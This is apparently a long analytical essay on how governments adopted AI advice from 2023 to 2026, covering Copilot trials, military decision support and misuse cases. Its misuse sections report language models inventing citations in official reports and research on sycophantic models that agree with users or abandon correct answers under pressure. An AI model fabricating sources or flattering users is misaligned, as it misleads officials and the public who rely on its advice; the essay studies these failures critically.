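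If Hoos is right that officials ignored analysis because it was unreliable, they should rely on AI most where they can check its answers and least where they can't. Her explanation would not fit officials who trust AI equally on this year's tax receipts and on a reform's social effects thirty years from now.

Faster uptake of AI in defence would be weak evidence for Wildavsky's conditions. Defence ministries have large technology budgets and buy many things early, so they might adopt AI first for reasons unrelated to experienced analysts or a tolerance for error. Secrecy would also make their uptake harder to compare with that of other ministries. Slower uptake in defence would be much more informative, because it would have happened despite these advantages.

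More analysis on every side of a dispute could help even if it doesn't settle the dispute. AI would have given the South Bronx a way to test the city's formula for itself, and the kind of expert help that better-connected neighbourhoods relied on to get fire companies reopened. The drawback is what Feldman and March called "a contest in (mostly unreliable) information". Decision makers who can't tell honest studies from slanted ones may sensibly discount them all, and then honest analysts lose influence too.

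The prediction about shared descriptions comes from Weiss's warning that bad ideas spread along with good ones. In the 1970s, an official's ideas about poverty came from many teachers, newspapers and books. If twenty departments now ask the same system to summarise the research on poverty, they may all receive the same framing and omissions. An error in those summaries would be hard to notice, because the departments would seem to have reached the same view independently.

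### Reasons to doubt the comparison

AI differs from earlier methods in ways that could make their record a poor guide. PPBS required a ministry to rebuild its accounts, and a housing model took years and a federal grant. An official can ask an AI system a question immediately, without telling anyone. Leaders and routines may constrain this use much less than they constrained program budgets.

The official can also argue with an AI advisor, which could narrow the gap between builders and users that Brewer complained of and provide some of the involvement that Buede valued. Allon could have asked one how a war with Syria would affect the Jordanian regime, one of the connections his experts had missed.

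AI could give advice without the comprehensive analysis that Lindblom criticised. Bendor found that muddling through had almost disappeared as a complete strategy, but that its main parts were thriving in computer science and operations research. Programs search close to the current solution, improve it by repeated trial and combine the knowledge of many people, often with some optimisation added. An AI advisor could do the same and suggest a next step that several parties would accept for different reasons, though this would still leave out anyone who wasn't among those parties. Working this way would avoid most of Lindblom's objection, and it is probably the best reason to think AI could influence decisions that PPBS could not.

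Officials may also trust AI too much. Apart from the New York fire models, the historical cases are little help in predicting what happens then.

These differences do more to weaken the predictions about how much officials will use AI than the prediction about top decisions. An official who uses AI privately and questions it well must still persuade colleagues with other goals and take the blame if the policy fails.

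The record is also thin. With about ten well-known cases, most of them American, and seven overlapping explanations, it is easy to find a combination of explanations that fits every case. The cases are not independent either. RAND, or people who had worked there, shaped the Pentagon's system, the health department's analysis office and New York's fire models, so a weakness in RAND's approach would appear in all three. Many of the explanations come from participants or critics who already knew the outcomes.

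Famous cases may also be unrepresentative because larger projects attract more historians and seem to succeed less often. *Not Well Advised*, a book on academics' advice to city governments, reports that strikingly little of the advice had any effect, and that larger and more ambitious efforts appeared to have less. If 10% of 20 large projects and half of 80 small ones succeeded, the true success rate would be 42%. If historians then wrote up half of the large projects and one in twenty of the small ones, without favouring failures, they would describe 14 projects and 3 successes, a rate of 21%. The small successes that nobody wrote about, such as a better schedule for a bus depot, are also the kind of work that AI makes cheapest.

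## How far governments have taken up AI advice, 2023 to 2026

Governments have bought AI mostly as office software. Officials use it to write up meetings, draft emails and prepare briefings, and several governments have measured how often they do so. No published study appears to have measured whether AI advice changed a government's choice of policy.

### The Copilot trials in Britain

Some of the most detailed usage figures come from Britain, where officials tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft office programs. The largest test gave licences to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations from 30 September to 31 December 2024, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Two of the 12 also published their own studies, the Department for Business and Trade in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*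 (2025) and the Department for Work and Pensions in DWP (2026).

| | Government Digital Service | Department for Business and Trade | DWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| Main evidence | 7,115 survey replies | 300 diaries, most covering one week in November | Survey of 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users |
| Time saved | 26 minutes a day | Small savings on most tasks | 19 minutes a day |
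| Productivity | Not measured | No evidence of improvement | Not measured |

About 80% of licence holders in the large trial were active users, which the Government Digital Service defined as anyone who had used Copilot at least once in the previous 30 days. That definition makes the figure compatible with the low use at Business and Trade, which counted 72 actions per licence holder over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. At Business and Trade, 64% of licence holders used Copilot in an average week and 30% on an average working day.

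The figure of 26 minutes a day is harder to accept. Respondents estimated their own savings by choosing a range, and the analysts took the midpoints. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, while about a fifth of licence holders were inactive in a typical month, so the survey probably reached the keener users. Just over a third of licence holders replied. If the rest saved nothing, the average for all 20,000 would be about nine minutes a day. If Business and Trade's 1.14 actions a day were typical, each action would have to save about 23 minutes to reach the reported total. Respondents reported saving 24 minutes when they drafted documents, but only nine on more frequent tasks such as scheduling meetings.

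DWP's trial was better designed because it asked people without licences about the same eight routine tasks and adjusted for job, grade and enthusiasm for AI. But staff got licences first come, first served, often through a manager or a colleague's nomination, and nobody had measured their work before the trial. The 19-minute figure is also self-reported.

Business and Trade's analysts were stricter, counting time as lost when a user discarded Copilot's output or did a task only because Copilot was there. They found small savings on most tasks but no evidence that the department got more done. Their evidence on that question was thin, and included interviews with only six colleagues who had no licence. The Government Digital Service couldn't tell what its users had done with the time they saved, and an official can finish a memo 24 minutes sooner without speeding up the department's decisions.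 The studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest.

Ministers were less cautious. In a written statement published the day the results came out, the government called the trial a "landmark" with a "robust methodology" (UK Parliament, 2025). It had already promised to "mainline AI into the veins" of the nation and to save tens of billions of pounds (Bowie, 2026, *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*). In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, warned that such claims were shaping policy and spending without strong enough evidence (Markson, 2026, *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*).

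For policy advice, it matters more what officials did with Copilot. The diaries at Business and Trade recorded 1,424 uses, including these:

| Task | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing or summarising a meeting | 234 | 16% |
| Writing an email | 167 | 12% |
| Summarising emails and other messages | 153 | 11% |
| Drafting a report or briefing | 114 | 8% |
| Brainstorming ideas | 82 | 6% |
| Analysing data | 48 | 3% |
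| Summarising research | 45 | 3% |

Data analysis and research summaries, the tasks closest to formal decision analysis, made up less than 7% of the total. Briefings matter too, since a minister may read one before deciding. But the diaries don't show which briefings reached a minister, or whether Copilot supplied an argument or only edited the wording.

Policy staff in the larger trial had particular trouble with Copilot. They found that it picked out the main themes of a document well but struggled with nuance and with sources that contained conflicting opinions. This was a serious weakness, because much of policy work involves such sources. But the trials used the Copilot of late 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then, so the trials can't show how policy staff would get on with current ones.

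### Tools for policy staff

The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* names policy making as one of the areas of civil service work that AI could change most. The British government has built some tools for this work, including a set called Humphrey that it announced in January 2025. In that set, Redbox summarised documents and drafted briefings, and Consult sorted the public's replies to consultations into themes. Parlex searched decades of parliamentary debate so that officials could judge how MPs might react to a proposal.

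The Scottish Government tried Consult on a consultation that had drawn more than 2,000 responses about cosmetic procedures such as fillers. British officials announced in May 2025 that Consult's results were almost identical to those of human analysts. They estimated that it could save 75,000 days of work a year across about 500 consultations.

Consult suits its setting well. It takes over part of the reading and summarising that departments already have to do, and officials can check its themes against the public's original replies. But a consultation summary is only one input to a decision, and getting it sooner may not lead a minister who has already chosen a policy to reconsider.

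Officials also have to choose how to use a model to analyse documents. An analyst might paste a single document into a chat window or have a script send a whole archive to a commercial model. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) reports that Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle tested four ways of using language models on 63 United Nations texts and found no technical criterion for preferring one. Turobov and Coyle treat the choice as a governance decision because it trades off speed, cost, depth and oversight and shapes the evidence a government will act on, though in practice a junior analyst with a deadline may make it without telling anyone.

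Summarising research is a harder test for AI. In *Exploring the Utility of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Tools*, Avis, Ball and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots, AI research assistants and tools for systematic reviews on 19 products from a programme that the Foreign Office funds to write quick evidence reports for its staff. They conclude that the tools showed promise in the early stages of research but were of limited use for complex, multi-part questions. Like the Copilot results, this finding may date quickly.

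Security rules might explain some of the low use in government, but analysts at think tanks, which have far fewer secrets to protect than ministries, were also slow to adopt AI. *Generative artificial intelligence in policy analysis* draws on a survey sent to 554 analysts at 94 British think tanks and eight interviews. It found that generative AI played a "rather insignificant role" in their policy analysis at the time.

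### Demand from the top in Whitehall

British leaders have publicly and repeatedly called for AI in government. Parker recalls in *Harder, better, faster, stronger* that Oliver Dowden, deputy prime minister in the last Conservative government, called it a "silver bullet". In March 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, called it a "golden opportunity" and promised to use it to cut "flab" from the civil service, according to Civil Service World's *'We don't want a bigger state'*. Both were mainly asking for a cheaper or more efficient state, whereas McNamara had wanted studies that would help him choose between weapons.

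Antonia Romeo became Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service, in early 2026. In May, Romeo (2026) invited nominations for an AI Innovation Award, whose winners would receive vouchers, a signed certificate and a chance to present their work to ministers. Hill (2026) reported in *Eight ways the Cabinet Secretary could fix Whitehall* that she added leading the adoption of AI to her published objectives in early November. Hill also warned that civil servants were tired of reforms that had promised much but delivered little.

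The cabinet secretary gave her first annual lecture at the London School of Economics on 10 November, with the prime minister in the audience. Her main proposal was for small "Frontier Teams" inside departments, with explicit permission to redesign public services and the internal processes behind them. Loosemore (2026), in *What the Cabinet Secretary's new Frontier Teams will need*, welcomed nearly all of it. Loosemore, who worked at the Government Digital Service in its early days, urged the teams not to buy "a chatbot here and a copilot licence there", though a new £50 million AI fund in the Budget would tempt them to. The teams mainly work on how the state delivers services. Their success might mean that people get benefits faster and can ask about bin collections more easily, but it could leave the way ministers choose policies unchanged.

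In the lecture *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, Romeo (2026) also touched on responsibility for decisions, describing the Carltona principle from a 1943 court case. Under this principle, a decision an official makes on a minister's behalf is legally the minister's own. This applies when the official accepts a chatbot's recommendation, even if the minister does not know about the chatbot.

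Outsiders can't easily find out how often governments use AI to help write policy advice. British departments publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, describing algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. Departments had published only 33 records by January 2025, and a parliamentary committee criticised the slow progress. Even a complete set wouldn't show which advice to ministers AI had helped write, because the records describe tools rather than individual uses. When a member of the House of Lords asked in March 2026 what guidance officials had on using AI to draft policy advice, the minister pointed to general guidance and training, including an online AI Knowledge Hub launched in May 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

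### Memoranda, inventories and rules in Washington

In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, issued two memoranda, one on how agencies should use AI and one on how they should buy it. Each agency had to name a chief AI officer, and the larger ones had to publish a strategy for removing obstacles to AI. Agencies also had to write a policy on generative AI, take extra precautions with "high-impact" systems and keep publishing a yearly inventory of their uses of AI.

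Like Johnson's 1965 instruction, the memoranda went to every large agency at once and called for plans on a timetable. But they don't require agencies to use AI to analyse policy choices, so an agency could comply fully by using it only to sort post.

The Government Accountability Office compared the inventories of 11 agencies and found that reported uses of AI rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, while uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. These counts are a poor measure of AI's influence, because a single entry can be a chatbot open to 50,000 people or a program that one office tried for a month. The Defense Department doesn't have to list its individual uses, so the inventories don't show whether it is ahead.

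Chatbots spread across the civilian agencies during 2025. The General Services Administration, which buys supplies for other agencies, gave its own staff a chatbot in March. In August it opened USAi, a shared platform where other agencies could try models from several companies, and negotiated deals that gave agencies leading commercial chatbots for a dollar or less for the first year. The Department of Health and Human Services made ChatGPT available to all its employees in September. At those prices, agencies could sign up with almost no reason to, so the number with access is poor evidence that anyone there wanted advice from AI.

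Some American agencies have brought AI much closer to policy by using it on regulations. In July 2025 *The Washington Post* described an internal presentation by the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team. It had an AI tool meant to find which of about 200,000 federal regulations the law no longer required, and the team hoped to eliminate half of the 200,000. According to the presentation, the housing department had already used the tool to make decisions on more than 1,000 sections of regulation in under two weeks.

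The administration had decided to deregulate before anyone ran the tool, but the tool may well have influenced which rules went on the list. To find out, someone would have to compare the list with one that officials drew up without the tool, and check how many of the tool's suggestions the department's lawyers rejected.

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Transportation Department planned to have Google's Gemini write first drafts of its rules and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. The department's general counsel told staff that the rules only had to be "good enough". This plan adds AI to an existing routine, which is where new methods have tended to take hold. But it shortens only the drafting stage, and a rule drafted in a day still has to go through public comment and White House review.

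### Military decision support

Wildavsky's conditions suggested that defence ministries would take up AI advice first. They have certainly used AI for longer in operations. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to recognise objects in drone video. The software company Palantir largely built its successor, the Maven Smart System, which puts satellite images, sensor reports and the positions of military units on one map. The system helps staff identify possible targets and match them with weapons that could strike them. It had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, and NATO bought a version that spring.

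Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, studied how an American army corps used the system in exercises. In 2024 she reported that a targeting team of about 20 people could match the output of one that had needed about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That saving is far larger than any in the Copilot trials, but a comparison of output doesn't show whether the team chose its targets better.

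Targeting is also very different from policy advice. Commanders have already decided to fight, they broadly agree on what counts as success, and they often learn within hours whether a strike hit. Targeting is therefore closer to wartime operations research than to the force planning Enthoven's office did.

The Pentagon's Thunderforge project comes closer to planning. In March 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI to build AI agents that would help its Pacific and European commands draft plans and test them in simulated wars. A commander could use the system to compare courses of action, much as McNamara's analysts compared forces. There is no public evidence on whether it has changed a plan.

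Defence has no clear lead over civilian departments in using AI for ordinary staff work. The US Air Force opened an experimental chatbot, NIPRGPT, in June 2024, about six months before the Department of Homeland Security launched its own. But the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for about three million military and civilian personnel, in December 2025, three months after Health and Human Services gave ChatGPT to its whole staff. Pete Hegseth told everyone in the Pentagon's workforce to start using GenAI.mil immediately, and the Pentagon counted more than a million users within about two months. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence was not among the 12 organisations in the large Copilot trial, although it may have run unpublished trials of its own.

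### Australia and the United Arab Emirates

Australia tested Copilot in the first half of 2024, before Britain did. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* drew on more than 2,000 participants from over 50 agencies and on six evaluations that agencies had run themselves. Participants found the benefits limited to specific features and tasks. One participant feared that Copilot could leave staff without deep knowledge of their subjects. This would be a particular problem for policy advisers, who need that knowledge to notice when a fluent summary is wrong.

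ANU's *The future of Generative AI in policy work* (Hart, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate study of senior public servants in 22 Australian agencies, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. The study recorded attitudes and expectations, so it could not show an effect on decisions. The researchers also asked Copilot to check their report for errors. It found none but suggested simpler wording in places, much the same help that British officials were getting from it.

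The United Arab Emirates has announced plans that go further than either country's. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to connect the country's laws with court rulings and public services, track their effects and suggest changes. The government expected this to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. Two months later the prime minister announced that a national AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026.

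The UAE and Albania are among the few governments that have given an AI system a place in the cabinet. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed a system called Diella as minister responsible for public procurement, though awarding contracts mostly involves applying policy rather than choosing it. A cabinet seat does not guarantee influence. Outsiders have little way to learn what the UAE's system recommends or how often ministers agree with it, and the country has no opposition parties to demand the records.

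### Whether the advice changed a policy

Some leaders consult AI directly. In March 2025 *New Scientist* published the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, obtained under freedom of information law. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. That August the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often used chatbots for a second opinion. Both men got their answers without an analyst, a budget cycle or a government-wide system, though neither case shows that an answer changed a policy.

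One insider's account suggests that AI advice might matter when policy is made in a hurry. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026), who used to run the data science team in Downing Street, describes seeing "four blokes from the same school" make policy overnight for announcement in the morning. No analyst could have finished a study in that time, but an AI system could have searched the evidence and listed the main objections within minutes.

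Gilbert's longer example is less encouraging. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice began a £3.7 billion reform that handed supervision of lower-risk offenders to 21 private companies, paid partly by results. Reoffending figures took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute them to a particular company. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits, and it went ahead without a pilot although probation staff objected. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but those who did committed 22% more offences each. Ending the contracts early cost another £467 million.

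People working in probation had already spotted the problem with the payments, and an AI advisor probably would have too. Gilbert thinks failures like this nearly always happen because nobody asked the right questions, especially of the staff who would have to carry out the policy. AI makes asking easier, and perhaps less embarrassing, but it gives ministers no new reason to listen to answers they don't want to hear.

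A government could measure how often AI analysis changes a minister's choice. Officials would record which option the minister favoured before any AI analysis, provide the analysis in a randomly chosen half of cases, and record the final choice in all of them. The cases without AI analysis are needed because ministers also change their minds without it. With 200 decisions in each group, the study could fairly reliably detect an effect of ten percentage points. Random assignment is possible in a ministry, since the Department for Business and Trade gave about 30% of its Copilot licences to a random sample of staff. It would be harder to persuade ministers to record their first preferences, because opponents might later find them.

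### How the predictions have done

| Prediction | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Officials use AI heavily for drafting and summaries | Borne out |
| AI analysis seldom changes top decisions | Undecided |
| Regular use follows leaders' demand | Undecided |
| Requirements to use AI analysis mostly produce paperwork | Undecided |
| Defence ministries take up AI advice first | Borne out for targeting, undecided for policy advice |

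Drafting and summarizing are the most common uses in every set of usage figures that lists tasks, though at 1.14 actions a day, "heavily" was an exaggeration in 2024. There is no documented case in which AI reversed a major policy. That fits the prediction about top decisions, but it would also fit if AI often changed decisions and nobody recorded it. It is also consistent with the rival view that analysis mainly lacked skilled analysts, since that view allows a few years for good systems to have an effect.

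The evidence on leaders' demand tends to support the prediction. DWP found that managers and colleagues often encouraged staff to take up Copilot, and some users at Business and Trade held back when their managers were hesitant. Business and Trade also allocated some licences at random, which provides similar evidence about individuals. People who had volunteered for Copilot returned about 35% of their diaries, against about 18% for people who received it by chance, although respondents in the two groups were similarly satisfied. But almost every government with published figures also has leaders who want AI, so there is little to compare them with. Britain has changed prime minister since Starmer's speech and its push for AI has continued, but the Cabinet Secretary is at least as keen on AI as Starmer was.

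The evidence on mandates is inconclusive because hardly any government has required agencies to give decision-makers an AI comparison of their options, as Reagan's 1981 order did with cost-benefit analysis. OMB required agencies to have AI officers, strategies and inventories, and Hegseth ordered people to use a chatbot, but neither required such a comparison. The Emirati cabinet's AI advisory member may be the closest thing to such a requirement.

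## How AI advice to governments is misused

Since May 2025, reporters, academics and lawyers have found invented sources in official documents in the United States, Australia, Canada and South Africa. These are the easiest misuses of AI to prove, because anyone can look up a footnote, while outsiders can rarely tell whether AI changed a minister's mind. They are probably not the most harmful, since advice can mislead a minister even when every footnote is correct.

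### Invented sources

A language model writes a reference the way it writes everything else, by producing text that is likely to come next. Unless it looks the reference up, it can cite an article that doesn't exist and attribute it to a real researcher and a real journal.

In May 2025 a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic illness in children, which cited more than 500 sources. For NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*, two reporters contacted the listed authors, checked the journals' tables of contents, and concluded that seven of the sources did not exist. When they searched for the exact title of a paper on asthma drugs, they found only the commission's report. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, counted four invented titles and three articles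 whose findings the commission had misdescribed. Some of the report's links contained "oaicite", a fragment that ChatGPT users have seen in its output. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and did not say whether anyone had used AI.

The health department then replaced the invented sources with real ones and said the substance was unchanged. That was true in some cases. For example, the original report said that 20% to 25% of adolescents had symptoms of anxiety, and the new source gave 21%. But no real source turned up for the claim that 25% to 40% of mild asthma cases were "overprescribed", so the department deleted the figures and kept the claim that doctors overprescribe. If people keep a conclusion after losing the evidence for it, the evidence probably wasn't why they reached it.

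In Australia, the employment department paid Deloitte AU$440,000 to review the computer system behind automatic penalties for welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report cited a colleague's book he had never heard of, according to the Associated Press (2025). He found up to 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a judge, and alerted the media. He thought the quotation was the most serious error, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law.

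The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* (2025) include the letters that followed. Deloitte admitted that it had used generative AI to complete citations and summarise a court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Its own policy required staff to tell the client, but they hadn't. The department demanded its final payment back, AU$97,587.11 or about 22% of the price, and Deloitte agreed to repay it. The corrected report discloses the use of AI, but in its covering letter Deloitte described that disclosure as covering only the use the department had approved, which was analysing computer code.

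Deloitte's Canadian firm had similar trouble a few weeks later. Paoli (2025), *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes fake studies under real researchers' names in a provincial government's plan for its shortage of nurses and doctors. ETSII UPM's *When AI «hallucinates»* (2025) notes that the official line in both countries was that the errors left the conclusions unchanged. That may well be true, since consultants can reach a recommendation by reading code and interviewing staff, then add the references at the end. But the references are then what Rudge called "tokens of legitimacy", and a reader who trusts the report because of them is mistaken.

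South Africa's case reached the cabinet, which approved a draft national AI policy in the spring of 2026 (African News Agency, 2026). The communications department published the draft on 10 April. News24 then found that several of the cited journals were fictitious (ITWeb, 2026). At least 10% of the academic references were invented, according to DLA Piper (2026). The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. He thought the most plausible explanation was that staff had included AI-generated citations without checking them (Peyton, 2026). According to Scroll.in, this was the first time a government had withdrawn a document over AI hallucinations.

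In June 2026 the American health department told organisations with grants to prevent teenage pregnancy that they must teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. Its notices cited seven articles in support. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that Kate Talmor, a lawyer for groups suing the department, looked them up. Two did not exist, and three had real authors but had never appeared in the journals cited. The nearest real articles didn't support the claims either. The department had cited one of them on how adolescents make decisions, but it was about sexually transmitted infections in adults with several partners.

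Congress reserves three quarters of the program's money for approaches rigorously proven to work, but the department admitted in its notice that there was a "near absence" of body literacy standards nationwide. Crosscheck plausibly infers that the footnotes were there to fill this gap, though nobody has shown who wrote them. The judge called them "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but nobody has proved that AI was involved.

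Cooper's (2026) *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* blocked the policy while the case continues. HealthDay (2026) reports that the judge thought the changes "likely arbitrary and capricious". The order did not restore about $67 million in grants that the department had already ended, according to Common Dreams. Education Week (2026) quotes the opinion as saying the administration is "perfectly entitled" to its own views on teenage pregnancy, but the legal problem was how it had justified the new conditions.

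Officials were commissioning studies for the sake of appearances long before Feldman and March wrote about it in 1981. A consultant with a conclusion to defend still had to spend time finding real research to cite, and AI has removed most of that work. It has also made the practice easier to catch, because citing an invented article is much stronger evidence that nobody read the source than citing a real one. This may not last, since systems that search the web before they cite should invent fewer articles. The remaining errors will be citations of real articles that don't support the claim, which only someone who reads the articles will notice.

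### What officials do with the advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite other evidence that should lead one to reject it. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice only when it agrees with what one already believes. Public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both in three experiments in the Netherlands.

In one experiment, 605 citizens judged teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. The algorithm's predictions had no more influence than the expert's, contrary to what we would expect if people defer to machines. A second experiment, with 904 citizens, had the same result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept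 a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, partly relying on a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. They suspect that the scandal had made officials more careful, but civil servants might be more careful than other citizens even without a scandal. Because the design compares a machine with an expert, it would also miss people who trust both too much.

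Dutch police officers behaved more like the citizens. *‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, which varied whether the AI's recommendation matched the officers' own judgment and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched, whether or not they were explained. This gives officers some protection against bad advice, but also means that good advice will seldom correct a mistaken judgment.

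All of these experiments used short predictions or recommendations. A language model can also supply an argument for its recommendation, which may be harder to resist. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants who worked alone reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who had GPT-4. Current models would probably solve that problem, but they make mistakes on harder ones, where users are also less likely to notice the mistakes.

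The consultants had no stake in the answer, whereas the police officers had a view before they saw the advice. If that explains the difference, automation bias should be most common among junior officials who draft briefings on unfamiliar subjects, and selective adherence should be most common among ministers. Experiments on politicians fit this prediction. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues tested 954 Danish politicians and found that the politicians' prior attitudes distorted how they read evidence, and that more evidence increased the distortion. The Brazilian officials in Hjort's study showed no such bias, but probably few of them had a party line to defend on the effectiveness of a program for young children.

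West Midlands Police, an English force, made both errors in one case. In autumn 2025 it wanted to keep fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a match in Birmingham, and its intelligence mentioned an earlier match that had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, repeatedly denied to Parliament that the force had used AI, then admitted that Microsoft Copilot had produced the false reference, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*.

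The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, sent the Home Secretary its early findings in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). The chief inspector, Sir Andy Cooke, blamed confirmation bias, according to Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*. The force consulted Dutch police about a match with fan violence, but not police in Greece, Ukraine or Denmark, where the club had played more recently and more peacefully, according to a Commons statement on Westminster Brief. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (2026) wrote to MPs in August about its investigation of officers, staff and the former chief constable.

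A police force that wanted a ban in 1985 could also have been selective about whom it telephoned. Copilot added a false claim that suited the force, so nobody there had much reason to check it. The ban might well have gone ahead without the invented match, because the force had other material, which it had also used selectively.

### Models that agree with the user

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found in 2023 that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. They also tested five AI assistants, whose accuracy fell by as much as 27% when a user suggested a wrong answer. When asked whether it was sure, one of the assistants, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions.

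Developers have since tried to make their models less flattering. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it because the update had made the model too flattering, a problem the company's tests had missed. That August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave flattering replies to under 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%. But companies still face commercial pressure to make models flattering. In a 2025 study of 11 models, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, and that users trusted the flattering answers more. Companies have replaced most of these models, so the figures can't show how much a current model would flatter a minister.

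The wording of the question matters even if the model has no built-in tendency to please. An official who asks which flood defence has the lowest expected cost will get a comparison. If the official first mentions that the minister has promised a high wall, the prompt indicates which answer would be welcome. If the official asks for the best case for a high wall, the model will write a one-sided brief. That is a proper request, but the brief can mislead if it is filed without the question, because later readers may not realise it was meant to be one-sided.

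Officials can also get the estimate they want by asking repeatedly. In the first version of the flood example, the high wall beats the low bank if the chance of a heavy rise is above 0.4. Suppose an AI system's estimates vary from one attempt to the next, and one in ten is above 0.4. An official who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one such estimate. If a leading question raises the share to one in four, the chance rises to 94%. If the official files only that estimate, it will be misleading even if every answer was an honest attempt at the question.

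Ministers could always shop around for advice, but each attempt took weeks, cost money and involved someone who could refuse. Green and Kolesar, for example, who had professional reputations to protect, refused to back New York's plan for one-officer patrol cars. An official who dislikes a chatbot's answer can start a new chat and ask again without anyone else knowing.

### The same few models

Departments that buy AI advice from the same few companies may make the same mistakes. If five departments take independent advice and each adviser is wrong 10% of the time, all five will be wrong in one case in 100,000. If they all get the same answer from one model with that error rate, all five will be wrong in one case in ten.

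Buying models from several companies helps less than one might expect, because the models often make the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This is probably because companies train on much of the same text and use similar methods.

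Suppose two models each get 20% of four-option questions wrong, and an official accepts an answer only when they agree. If their errors are unrelated, the models will seldom agree on a wrong answer. In the correlated case below, each model misses half of the questions the other gets wrong, and when both are wrong, they pick the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

| | Unrelated errors | Correlated errors |
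|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 64% | 70% |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 1.3% | 6% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 2% | 8% |

The second model is still worth having, because an official who relied on only one would be wrong 20% of the time. But the official may treat agreement between the two models as near certainty, when the chance of error is four times as high as it seems.

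In April 2025, President Trump announced tariffs that depended largely on each country's trade surplus with the United States as a share of its exports there. People then asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for a simple way to set such tariffs, and all four suggested much the same formula. Nobody has shown that the White House used AI, and the formula is simple enough for a person to think of. But an official who had got it from one chatbot and checked it with another would have been reassured.

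A fault in a widely used language model can reach every government department on the same day, and the company that provides the model can change it for all of them at once, without any department deciding to change its methods. Departments have shared assumptions before, but RAND's methods spread over years, through people whose background was known, and a fault in the fire models harmed one city. There is no public case of several departments adopting the same AI error, though one would be difficult to spot.

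### Remedies

Governments most often promise human review. Ben Green, a policy scholar at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone, with the losses mainly in decision-making tasks. South Africa's draft policy had passed through the cabinet before anyone noticed the problems with its references.

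Review works better when the reviewer has a definite task. One official would need about 83 hours, or roughly two weeks, to look up 500 references at ten minutes each, while a program could check overnight that the articles exist. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to think first, for instance by making their own decision before seeing it. Participants gave their worst ratings to the designs that helped most, which may be why few products work this way. The method could also backfire with ministers, because someone who has committed to an answer in writing may be even keener to find advice that supports it.

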